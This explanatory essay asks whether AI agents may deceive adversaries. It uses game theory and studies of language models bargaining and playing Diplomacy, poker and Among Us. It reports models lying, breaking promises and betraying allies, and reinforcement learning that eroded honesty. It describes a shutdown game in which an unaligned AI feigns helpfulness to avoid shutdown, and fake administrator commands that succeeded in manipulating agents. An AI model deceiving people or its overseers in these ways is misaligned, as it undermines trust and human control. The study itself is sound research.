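# Should AI agents be barred from deceiving even their adversaries?

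## What counts as deceiving an adversary?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. An adversary is a party whose aims conflict with the agent's, such as a rival bidder, a hacker or a wartime enemy. People routinely deceive adversaries, and others often accept it, as with a poker bluff or a camouflaged gun. It is an open question whether AI agents should be allowed to do the same. A bluff can win a pot, a better price or a military advantage, but if agents routinely lie to opponents, opponents have less reason to believe an honest offer to stop fighting.

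Writers on the subject use "deception" for anything from a forged quotation to a refusal to answer. Philosophers disagree about the definition too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists well over a dozen rival definitions of lying alone.

### A false offer and three variants

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent is bargaining with a supplier's sales agent over a batch of parts. The manufacturer will pay at most $100 and the supplier will take no less than $70. These limits are their reservation values. No other supplier has made an offer, but the purchasing agent writes, "I have another offer at $80."

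Some language models lie when they negotiate. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compares how several models and people bargain, reports that some models fabricated their best alternative to a deal, GPT-o4-mini most of all. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate scenarios from business-school courses and measured how often each lied. The rates were about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with single digits or low double digits for xAI's models. These rates come from a judge who read the transcripts, so they depend on what the judge counted as a lie.

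The message about the $80 offer is a lie. On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false but presents as its own view of the facts, intending it to be believed. The statement need not actually be false. In a Sartre story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner still lied. Likewise, if a second supplier had emailed an $80 quotation that morning and the purchasing agent had not seen it, its message would be true but still a lie. The message would also be a lie if the sales agent disbelieved it.

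The same message is also a bluff, a move or claim that represents the agent's position as stronger than it is. But an agent can deceive without bluffing. For example, an army that hides its reserves to invite an attack makes itself look weaker than it is.

Suppose instead that the sales agent asks about other offers and the purchasing agent replies that it does not discuss them. The purchasing agent is withholding information, since it declines to reveal something without asserting anything false. The sales agent remains ignorant but has not acquired a false belief. However, if the purchasing agent knows that the sales agent has heard a false rumour of a rival quotation, and stays silent so that the sales agent will act on the rumour, some philosophers would call that deception by omission. Others restrict the word to cases where someone acts to create or reinforce the false belief.

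Suppose a purchasing agent writes to a supplier's sales agent, "I have been talking to other suppliers this week," when all of them have turned it down. The statement is true, but the sales agent will probably conclude, wrongly, that the buyer has other offers. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. On the traditional definition it is not a lie, because the speaker believes what it states, but it is plainly an attempt to deceive. A minority of philosophers would also call it a lie, because the speaker implies something it believes is false.

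In the last variant the agent makes no claim and opens with a bid of $50. A bid is a proposal, so it can't be a lie, but it does suggest a buyer with little money or little need, so it is a kind of bluff. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that opening prices heavily shaped the final agreements between language models, more than each side's valuation did. Whether a low bid deceives depends on what the other side takes it to mean, and experienced hagglers don't read a first bid as a limit. The wording around a price can change how it is read. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reproduces a negotiation over rice in which a seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price".

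Deception, then, is using words, silence or action to cause, or try to cause, a false belief that the other party has not agreed to risk. This definition differs from ordinary philosophical usage in two ways. First, it includes failed attempts, whereas philosophers mostly hold that a trick deceives only if someone falls for it. A rule for agents has to cover attempts because it must apply before anyone knows whether the trick will work. Second, it excludes poker bluffs, because players accept the risk of being misled when they sit down to play.

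Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a scale close to these distinctions. They had five models bargain over groceries and a judge model rate the better-informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 a misleading truth and 2 withholding without lying. When only one side knew the other's limit, the averages ran from 1.01 to 1.26. The informed agents rarely lied outright, but they misled or withheld information. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five bargainers, which is a reason for caution about the ratings.

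### Honesty, truthfulness and words that neither side takes at face value

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes honesty, which is asserting only what one believes, from truthfulness, which is asserting only what is true. If the manufacturer's manager falsely tells the purchasing agent that a rival has quoted $80, and the agent believes this and repeats it to the supplier, the agent is honest but not truthful. The supplier is still deceived, but by the manager rather than the agent.

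A rule that required only honesty would let a principal deceive an adversary by misinforming its own agent. Evans and colleagues add that training could have the same effect without anyone planning it, because a system rewarded both for honesty and for a useful falsehood can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. They therefore prefer standards of truthfulness, since an outsider can check whether a statement is true without first deciding what the AI system believes. The drawback is that a truthful agent must answer for mistakes it made in good faith, at least where it should have known better.

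Both standards concern assertions, and not every declarative sentence is one. A performative assertion is a statement that both sides know is not meant as the speaker's view, such as an actor's line or a debater's case for an assigned side. Bargaining talk may also be performative. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, and each knows the other does this. When one says "That is the highest I can go", Carson holds that the negotiator has not lied, because he has not guaranteed that the statement is true.

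The argument has two limits that matter for the purchasing agent. Carson's case concerns a negotiator's own minimum or maximum price, whereas a rival's $80 quotation is a fact about a third party, which is harder to excuse as part of the bargaining ritual. The argument also requires both parties to understand the convention. In the grocery experiments, when only one side knew the other's limit, the agents without that knowledge scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. When neither side knew the other's limit, scores were lower, between 1.44 and 2.05. Because the agents were not consistently sceptical, a bargainer could not safely assume that its counterpart had discounted what it said.

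Critics have objected that Carson's definition has an odder consequence. If a statement is a lie only where the listener could reasonably rely on it, then a notorious liar cannot lie to people who know his reputation. In a market full of AI agents, those that had lied often enough would no longer count as lying under this definition. The philosopher Roy Sorensen avoids this by defining lying as asserting what one does not believe, whether or not anyone is fooled, although he still has to explain what makes something an assertion.

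### A definition without intentions

All of these definitions refer to what the speaker believes or intends, and it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. One response is to define deception by its effects on behaviour, as *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) does for games in equilibrium, where each player's policy is a best reply to the other's. An agent has an incentive to deceive a target about some fact when two conditions hold. First, the agent's choice of policy changes what the target does, but would not if the target could see the fact directly. Second, the target acts differently from how it would act if it could see the fact.

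Their main example is a shutdown game. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), and only the system knows which. It chooses to help (1) or not (−1), and then the human leaves it running (1) or shuts it down (−1). The system's payoff is V times its own choice, plus 10 times the human's choice. The human's payoff is V times the human's choice.

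If the system helped only when aligned, the human would shut down any system that did not help, and an unaligned system would get 1 − 10 = −9. By helping, it gets −1 + 10 = 9. So both types help, and the human learns nothing about the system's type from its help. Leaving the system running and shutting it down are now worth the same to the human, 0 on average, and in the equilibrium Ward and colleagues study, the human never shuts it down. A human who could see V would shut down the unaligned type and earn 1 every time. Both conditions therefore hold, and checking them does not require knowing what the system wanted or believed.

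The $80 message passes the same test, at least loosely, since the formal definition covers policies in equilibrium and the message is a single act. It changes the price, it would have no effect if the sales agent could read the purchasing agent's inbox, and it leads the sales agent to make a concession it otherwise would not. Two surveys give similar tests in words. *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs to promote some outcome other than the truth, and *AI Deception* (2025) does so if the system's signals lead a receiver to act on a false belief in a way that benefits the system.

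The game definition does not require intent. In another example from Ward and colleagues' paper, a system rewarded for accurate predictions about a diamond in a vault reports the diamond's location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand. The definition counts this as deception, although the system gains nothing from the human's confusion. Later work adds a behavioural version of intent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that an agent intentionally causes an outcome if it would have been content with a different policy had that outcome been guaranteed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies this idea to a defender that is usually strong and occasionally weak, and that always stands its ground so that an attacker will take it for strong. If the attacker were certain never to attack, the weak defender would retreat,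 so it stands its ground to influence the attacker's decision. With intent added, the definition excludes accidental misleading.

The definition also doesn't depend on whether the deceiver is honest. In a third example, an AI system blocks an intelligence report that it has not read, and the definition can still apply, although the system has no belief of its own to misstate. Consent isn't a factor either, so the two conditions don't distinguish a poker bluff from a forged invoice. Most importantly, the definition covers withholding information. A purchasing agent that keeps its $100 limit secret meets the conditions because the sales agent acts differently from how it would with full information. Ward and colleagues call this breadth both a strength and a weakness. It may be desirable in a safety guarantee about a powerful system, but a bargaining rule this broad would forbid keeping secrets.

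### Four kinds of adversary

The consent clause means that the same act can be deception toward one adversary and not toward another.

An opponent in an agreed game has accepted the risk of being fooled. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that telling untruths to someone who has given "express Consent" to hear them is not lying. But this consent covers only deception that the rules allow. In poker, it covers bluffing but not faking a heart attack to escape a losing hand.

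People who bargain consent to something vaguer than game players do. By custom, both sides may hide their limits and start with a high or low offer, and two professionals may tolerate much more. A first-time house buyer may not know the custom. Bargaining also differs from most games because both sides can gain. In the example, any price between $70 and $100 leaves both better off than no deal.

The usual argument is that an attacker has no claim to the truth because it has agreed to nothing. Kant imagines a thief who seizes a man by the throat and demands to know where his money is. Kant thinks the victim who answers "I have no money" does not lie, since the thief knows he has no right to demand the truth. Charles Fried, who defines a lie as a kind of broken promise, thinks it is possible for the victim to lie to the thief. Sissela Bok similarly objects that it is surely possible to lie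 to a would-be murderer, and that whether the lie is justified is a separate question. Bok's position is more useful for writing rules, because it requires rule-writers to state and defend an exception instead of defining lying so that they don't need one.

An enemy in armed conflict is an attacker, but the two sides also have a legal relationship. The law of war permits ruses such as decoys and forbids perfidy, the betrayal of a trust that the law protects. Enemies also have to talk at some point, to arrange a truce or exchange prisoners, while a homeowner and a burglar generally do not.

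These categories describe relationships, which can change in the middle of a conversation. A hacker who locks a hospital's files is an attacker, and also becomes a bargaining counterpart after sending a ransom message.

### When words carry information

The damage a false message can do depends on whether anyone has reason to believe it. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and binds no one. The $80 claim is cheap talk because a buyer with no rival quotation can send it as easily as a buyer with one, so a sales agent who understands this should give it little weight. A costly signal is an action that others believe because a bluffer would lose too much by taking it. Say the sales agent's final offer is $85 and the purchasing agent lets it lapse. A purchasing agent with a real $80 quotation saves $5 by doing this, but one without it gives up a gain of $15 (100 − 85)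 unless the sales agent comes back at $80, which would raise the gain to $20. The bluffer should therefore let the offer lapse only if it thinks the chance of an $80 offer is above 15/20, or three in four. The signal fails if bluffing is worthwhile. In the shutdown game, the unaligned system gives up 2 by helping but avoids a loss of 20, so helping reveals nothing about which type it is. Some experiments separate talk from commitment in their rules. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), for example, keeps binding offers in a separate channel from free-text messages.

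### Three different prohibitions

People who say that agents should not deceive adversaries may have any of three rules in mind.

A ban on all deception would forbid the invented $80 quotation and the remark about talking to other suppliers. It would permit refusing to answer, and it would permit the $50 bid when both sides understand how haggling works. It would also forbid many things people do without embarrassment, such as leaving the lights on to fool burglars.

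A ban on lies alone would forbid only the invented quotation. It would still permit the misleading truth, as well as decoys and feints, which deceive without asserting anything. An agent good at choosing accurate words could follow this rule and still mislead its counterpart in most negotiations. Evans and colleagues propose a similarly narrow standard, which bars falsehoods, whatever the speaker believes, and permits silence.

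Another rule would ban deception only in certain kinds of message, perhaps ceasefire offers, surrenders, or statements that a principal has authorised a deal. The purchasing agent could still invent rival quotations, but it could not write "my principal accepts" when the principal had not. In one respect this rule is stricter than a ban on lies, since a technically accurate but misleading ceasefire offer would break it.

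An argument against one of these rules may not apply to the others. A poker program must bluff to play well, but that is not an objection to a ban on lies, because a bet is not an assertion. It is not an objection to a ban on deception either if the other players have agreed to the game.

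## What does an agent lose if it never bluffs in a game?

An agent that never bluffs at poker loses money to an opponent who knows this. A version of the game with a single bet is simple enough to show how much.

### A poker game with one bet

Suppose the pot holds 1 chip. The agent has the winning hand half the time, and it knows when it does, but the opponent doesn't. The agent can check, in which case both players show their hands and the better one takes the pot, or it can bet 1 chip. If it bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 chip, and then the better hand takes all 3 chips.

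If the agent bets only with winning hands, an opponent who knows this folds to every bet, because calling would always lose a chip. The agent wins the pot with its strong hands and nothing with its weak ones, so it earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 chips per hand on average, the same as if it never bet.

Now suppose the agent also bets with half of its weak hands. In every four hands, it bets with two strong ones and one weak one and checks the other weak one, so one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who calls wins 2 chips (the pot and the agent's bet) one time in three and loses 1 chip otherwise, which averages 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, the same as folding. The agent earns an average of 0.75 chips per hand whether the opponent always folds or always calls. If the opponent always folds, the agent takes the 1-chip pot on three hands out of four. If the opponent always calls, the agent wins 2 chips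 on each of the two strong hands, loses 1 on the bluff and gets nothing from the hand it checks, which averages (2 + 2 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75.

| Share of weak hands the agent bets | Agent's average if the opponent always folds | Agent's average if the opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An opponent who knows how often the agent bluffs will choose whichever response is worse for the agent. The agent can guarantee itself 0.75 by betting half its weak hands, but at any other rate this opponent can hold it to less. Bluffing with every weak hand guarantees the agent the same amount as never bluffing.

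The opponent has to mix its responses too. A bluff wins 1 chip when the opponent folds and loses 1 when the opponent calls, so it breaks even only if the opponent calls half the time. If the opponent called less often, the agent would bluff with every weak hand, and if it called more often, the agent would stop bluffing and win more with its strong hands. When the opponent calls exactly half the time, a strong bet earns 1.5 on average and a weak hand earns 0, which gives 0.75 again. This is the game's equilibrium, and it must include bluffs, because if the agent never bluffed, the opponent would always fold, and the agent could then take every pot by betting every hand.

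So an agent that never bluffs earns 0.25 chips a hand less than it could, a drop of one third, but only if the opponent adjusts. If the opponent kept calling half the time, the agent would still average 0.75 chips a hand, because its strong bets would still earn 1.5.

An agent can bluff more often when it makes larger bets. With a bet of 3 chips into the same pot, it can bluff three times for every four strong bets. A caller then wins 4 chips three times in seven and loses 3 chips four times in seven, breaking even on average, and the agent earns 0.875 chips a hand. Libratus, the program that beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, made many bets larger than the pot. Its developer Noam Brown recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that these overbets were difficult for the human players because they could not tell whether the program was bluffing.

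Algorithms can learn to bluff in different ways. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) compared two of them on a simplified poker game used in research. One learned from the results of its own play, and the other worked out its strategy by analysing the game. Both bluffed, the first more cautiously but with more success, and they performed about equally well overall.

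### Bets and bids

A ban on lies would not weaken a poker program, because a bet is neither true nor false. Under the rules, a bet means only that the opponent must match it or give up the pot, whatever cards the bettor holds. The opponent may infer that the bettor has a strong hand, but the bettor has not said so. Libratus had no way to lie, since players in its matches could communicate only through the size and timing of their bets.

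A ban on all deception would limit the agent in the example to 0.5, unless the ban exempted games whose players have agreed to be fooled.

Even a ban that covers only lies is hard to apply to Liar's Poker. Each player holds a row of digits that the others can't see, and the players take turns bidding on how often some digit appears in all the rows together, until somebody challenges the last bid. A bid of "seven fours" is worded as a factual claim, and the player may think it is probably false. Everyone at the table understands the bid as a move in the game, so it is a performative assertion and not a lie. But a monitor that only compared an agent's sentences with its beliefs would flag it.

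In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly on a reduced version of Liar's Poker by having it play against itself. Solly won more than half its hands, played at the level of elite humans, and did better than leading language models. Its win rate doesn't separate the value of false bids from the value of judging other players' bids well, so it gives no figure for bluffing alone to compare with the 0.25 chips in the poker example.

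### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Poker is a game of pure conflict, where whatever one player wins the other loses. In such games communication "has no value", as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues put it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, because no player has a reason to believe what an opponent volunteers. They chose Diplomacy because talk matters there. Seven players, each running a European power at the start of the twentieth century, compete for territory. Every turn they negotiate in private and then all submit their orders at once. Units can support another player's attack, so two players who tell each other the truth can both gain, but nothing binds them to what they said.

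In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta built Cicero, a Diplomacy program that combined a language model with a planner. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's orders, and the language model then wrote messages that matched those orders. The researchers note that this made Cicero more honest but risked telling a rival which of the rival's territories it meant to attack, so they added filters that blocked messages likely to hurt Cicero's position. They wanted Cicero to withhold its plans where a human player might lie about them. Cicero played 40 games in an online league without revealing that it was a program. It scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

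Mike Lewis, one of the researchers behind Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero, said it was "designed to never intentionally backstab", although it sometimes changed its mind, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. The survey *AI Deception* disputes this, citing games in which Cicero made commitments it never intended to keep and broke deals. In one, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia in breach of an agreement, then said it had expected Russia to betray it. When a technical fault stopped the program for ten minutes, it explained its absence to another player with a story about a girlfriend.

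Part of the disagreement comes from what the design controlled. It tied each message to the orders Cicero planned at that moment, but the planner recalculated those orders whenever Cicero sent or received a message, so Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan and break it minutes later. The link was weaker for later turns, where the language model worked from a prediction of what a human player would do instead of Cicero's own plan. The design also tied messages only to moves, so it did nothing to keep Cicero truthful about other things, such as whether it had a girlfriend. Meta's claim is fair as a description of how Cicero discussed the current turn, but too strong as a description of how Cicero behaved.

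It would help to know whether a player who broke a promise had planned to. In the repeated games Shi, Zhang and colleagues designed for *When Agents Lie*, language models first settle on a private intention, then announce a move, then act, so the researchers can tell a planned lie from a change of mind.

In 24 games against people, totalling more than 200 player-hours, Cicero won nearly every time while deceiving and persuading less than the humans did (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*). To measure deception, the researchers had players mark which messages were lies and also compared what each player promised with what they then ordered. People could reliably identify Cicero as a machine.

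Cicero's messages seem to have had little to do with its success, so this may not be good evidence that an agent loses little by being honest. Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other, with only three of the seven copies allowed to communicate. Playing France, the easiest country, was worth 2.8 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than playing an average one. The most useful form of communication was worth 0.2 more than sending random messages, and the margin of error included zero. If what Cicero said hardly mattered, then whether it was true hardly mattered either. Honesty might do more to hurt or help a player that depended on its allies.

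Cicero's opponents also didn't know its policy. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* argued that honesty works surprisingly well in Diplomacy, "but not if your opponents know you will never betray them", since they can then safely leave their borders with Cicero undefended. The honest poker player has the same problem. But in Diplomacy, a player known to keep its word is also a more attractive ally, a benefit that doesn't exist in poker.

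### Language models at the Diplomacy board

In June 2025 the media company Every set ordinary chatbots to play Diplomacy against each other. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, each of which could send up to five messages per negotiating phase, in private or to everyone. Its main finding was that the most successful models learned to lie and betray. OpenAI's o3 won most of the games. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) counts 15 runs, one of them won by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one game o3 persuaded Anthropic's Claude to abandon its alliance with Gemini by suggesting a four-way draw, then turned on Claude, eliminated it and won. In another, o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany.

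The Claude models did badly at Diplomacy and, according to Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025), preferred peace "even when it meant certain defeat". This looks like the clearest case of a model losing because it was reluctant to deceive, but the contest can't show that honesty caused the defeat. A player who won't attack a neighbour loses even if it lies constantly, and o3 may have been the better strategist.

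Alex Duffy, who built the contest, then ran a more controlled version with Paech and colleagues, described in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). They had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of the same small model, and scored it on survival, territory and speed of victory. o3 came first with 41.2 points and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 second with 40.6. The score table includes no Claude models, so it doesn't show how the peaceable players would have done.

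For four models the researchers also counted broken promises, using GPT-4o to pick out each promise and check it against the orders that followed. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.5, about a point behind Kimi-K2 and well within the margins of error, so breaking more promises gave Kimi-K2 no clear advantage. The count includes promises that a model failed to carry out by mistake, which matters because the game rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid. Promises to support another player's units were among the most often broken, and they are also among the harder ones to carry out correctly.

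Duffy and colleagues tested lying separately, in a position where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and both lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Fake administrator commands, a cruder kind of deception, succeeded 31% of the time. All the targets were copies of one small model, and each trial lasted a single round of negotiation, so no target had the chance to discover a lie and retaliate.

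### Deception without lies in Among Us

Among Us is a party game in which a few hidden impostors try to kill the rest of the crew before the crew finish their tasks or vote the impostors out. An impostor who told the truth when asked would lose at once. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games with 4 to 8 players, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew and impostor numbers. Copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 played every role. After each reported death or emergency call, the surviving players had three rounds of discussion and then voted.

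The researchers used Gemini to sort deceptive statements into types. Equivocation, meaning vague talk that misleads without being literally false, made up 91.2%. For example, an impostor might say that it had been near Storage but hadn't really seen what happened. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and Gemini could not classify the rest. A ban on lies would still allow nearly all of these statements.

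Equivocation rose as more players were voted out, but no type of deception predicted who won. The number of impostors mattered far more. This model would have lost little by giving up outright lies, but it hardly told any, and a more capable liar might have found them useful. The researchers also applied the same categories to innocent crew members, who had nothing to hide, so part of what they counted as equivocation may be a chatbot's ordinary vagueness.

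### How much carries over outside games

The poker result is exact, but it depends on conditions that few real conflicts meet. The pot is fixed, so the agent's gain is always the opponent's loss, and the players never need each other's help. A player caught bluffing has broken no promise, and nobody holds it against them in the next hand. But when a buyer and a seller can both profit from a deal, a lie meant to get a better price can also prevent the sale.

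An agent can lose by betraying opponents it will meet again. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes tests in which models met repeatedly and could cooperate or betray each other. Gemini's models did relatively worse in longer games because their betrayals were more likely to make opponents stop trusting them for good. OpenAI's more forgiving models gained some advantage in those games.

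But a longer game isn't enough to protect the cooperative player. *So Long Sucker*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports 162 games in which four AI models played a board game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. To win it, a player must eventually betray its allies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of the short games and only 10% of the long ones, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 9% to 90%. The results differ from the other tests because of the rules. More time lets players punish a traitor when they can do well by cooperating to the end, but it gives the better schemer more opportunities when only one player can win and betrayal is the way to do it.

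Players of these games also accept that others may lie to them, and they can guard against it. A supplier reading an email about a rival quotation has not agreed to this, so the same lie might work better on the supplier and do more harm. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that the techniques carry over to other settings, since an agent that builds false trust in a game uses much the same methods as a fraudster. That argument rests on a review of 18 papers, not an experiment, and it doesn't address whether an agent that refused to deceive would lose.

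## Does lying pay in negotiation?

A simple bargaining model published in 1983 by the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson shows how much a haggler gains from a misleading offer and how much both sides lose when it prevents a sale.

### A bargain with sealed bids

A seller has an item that costs it between 0 and 1, and a buyer values the item at between 0 and 1. Every amount in that range is equally likely, and each side knows only its own figure. Both write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade midway between the two prices. Otherwise there is no sale.

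If both sides write down their true figures, they trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, which happens half the time. In those cases the gap between value and cost averages 1/3, and they split it equally, so each gains 1/6. Over all meetings, each side's expected gain is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

Suppose the buyer knows that the seller bids honestly. If the buyer bids b, the seller's cost is below b with probability b, and in those cases it averages b/2. The price then averages (b + b/2)/2 = 3b/4. A buyer with value v therefore expects to gain b × (v − 3b/4), which is largest when b = 2v/3. That bid gives an expected gain of v²/3, which averages 1/9 (0.111) over all meetings because v² averages 1/3. The seller expects b²/4 = v²/9, or 1/27 (0.037) on average. Compared with both sides bidding honestly, the buyer gains 0.028 and the seller loses 0.046. The seller's loss is larger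 because some worthwhile sales no longer happen.

A seller that expects low bids will ask for more than its cost. In one equilibrium of the game, the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus 1/12 and the seller asks two thirds of its cost plus 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.9 bids 0.683, a seller with a cost of 0.3 asks 0.45, and they trade at the midpoint, 0.567. But a seller with a cost of 0.7 asks 0.717, so there is no sale, although the two could have shared a gain of 0.2.

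In this equilibrium the two sides trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. That happens in 9 meetings out of 32, and the gap then averages 1/2. The combined gain averages 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64 per meeting, so each side expects 9/128 (0.070).

Economists say a buyer who bids below their value, or a seller who bids above their cost, is shading. If each side must choose between honest bids and the equilibrium's shaded bids, the average gains are as follows.

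| | Seller honest | Seller shades |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer honest | 0.083 each | Buyer 0.053, seller 0.106 |
| Buyer shades | Buyer 0.106, seller 0.053 | 0.070 each |

The shading side gets 0.106 here rather than 0.111 because the equilibrium bids are designed for an opponent that shades too. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because shading earns more whatever the other side does, but if both shade, each earns about a sixth less than if both were honest. An agent that is honest while the other side shades earns the least. This holds for a single meeting, and bargainers who expect to meet again may have reasons to behave differently.

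### Why changing the rules does not remove the problem

In the same year Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no change to the bargaining procedure can remove the dilemma in general. They considered cases in which both limits are private and neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. No procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen in these cases if both sides take part voluntarily, neither gains by misreporting its limit, and nobody else puts in money.

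The example shows why. Suppose a procedure led to trade whenever the value exceeded the cost. A buyer with value v would then trade with probability v. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount d could report v instead, trade just as often on the same terms, and gain d more from each trade. To keep the higher-value buyer honest, the procedure has to leave it at least v × d better off than the buyer with value v. Adding up these steps from zero, a buyer with value v must expect at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across buyers. The same argument for the seller gives another 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but trade happens only half the time and produces an average gain of 1/3 when it does, for a total of 1/6.

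A procedure could allow a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by some minimum, giving up the less valuable trades. The same calculation shows that the gains cover what both sides need only if that minimum is at least 1/4, which is the minimum in the sealed-bid equilibrium. So two sides who shade their bids already do as well as they could under any honest procedure of this kind.

A cruder way to remove the reason to lie is to fix the price at 1/2 in advance and ask each side only whether it accepts, since neither gains by answering falsely. The two sides trade a quarter of the time, and each gains 1/4 on average when they do. Each therefore expects 1/16 (0.063), slightly less than when both shade their offers.

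The theorem assumes that the parties will misreport their limits whenever they gain by it, so it would not apply to two agents that always reported truthfully. Together they could earn the full 1/6, about 19% more than the 9/64 they get by shading. But the table shows why neither would want to be the only truthful one.

### What a false claim adds to a low bid

Nobody in this model lies, because a bid is not an assertion, so a ban on lying would not change any figure in the table. But a buyer that values the item at 0.9 would be making a false claim about its limit if it said "I cannot go higher than 0.45".

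We can measure what such a claim is worth by changing the game so that the buyer may send a message and the seller then names one final price. If the buyer truthfully reveals its value and the seller believes it, the seller asks for exactly that much and the buyer gains nothing. If the buyer says nothing, the seller's best price is halfway between its own cost and 1, which gives the buyer an average gain of 1/24 (0.042) and the seller 1/12 (0.083).

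If the buyer lies and the seller believes it, the buyer does best by claiming it will pay at most half its true value. A seller whose cost is below that limit asks for exactly that amount. A buyer with value v therefore trades with probability v/2 and gains v/2 from each trade, for an expected gain of v²/4, which averages 1/12 over all buyer values. The seller's gain averages 1/24. Compared with the silent case, the lie moves 1/24 from the seller to the buyer, so their average gains are swapped.

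The message is cheap talk, so the seller has good reason to ignore it, and the buyer then gets 1/24, the same as if it had kept quiet. An agent that refuses to lie about its limit therefore loses something only against a counterpart that believes such lies. An agent forced by a rule to disclose its limit would lose much more, because it would lose even what it earns by staying quiet.

A false claim can also lose the liar a sale. An appendix to *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that involved a false claim about cost. The buyer's final offer was 26, which would have given the seller a gain of 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. The seller rejected it, and both got nothing. One conversation can't show that the false claim caused the failure, but a seller that has overstated its cost must contradict itself to accept a price below the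 cost it claimed.

### Bargainers trained for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran grocery negotiations using a version of the sealed-bid game with up to six rounds. In each round the buyer and seller submitted a price and a message at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the prices crossed. The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit and ran 320 negotiations for each of five models, with each model negotiating against a copy of itself.

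Between 97.5% and 100% of the negotiations in each condition ended in a deal. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the researchers chose the limits so that the buyer's was always higher. For the bag of rice, the seller's limit was never above $2.10 and the buyer's was never below it, so a price of $2.10 would always have suited both.

Among these models, bargainers who knew both sides' limits got less of the gain than those who knew only their own, although theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers took 70% of the available gain and sellers took 29%, with the rest lost to failed deals. With GPT-5.5, the split was 59% to 41%. The pattern was the same in every model, and also when the buyer was the informed side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute it to the informed side conceding toward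 the uninformed side's ambitious opening price. The informed agents' low honesty scores show that they misled their counterparts, but they still got the smaller share.

In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, the seller, Claude Opus 4.7, lied and got a good result. It would have accepted $1.32, and the buyer would have paid $2.64. After opening at $3.20, the seller wrote that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time" and later that it could not go below $2.30. They agreed on $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the gain from the trade. The high opening price may have helped as much as the lies did. The seller wrote in its private notes that it planned to open high and concede slowly.

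The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was the trained side's share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, and compared each trained model with the untrained one on identical cases.

Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. The buyer's share of the gain rose by 34 percentage points with GRPO and 37 with CISPO, while the buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35 on a 0 to 4 scale. Training the seller raised prices, and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. The training did not reward deception and even included a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

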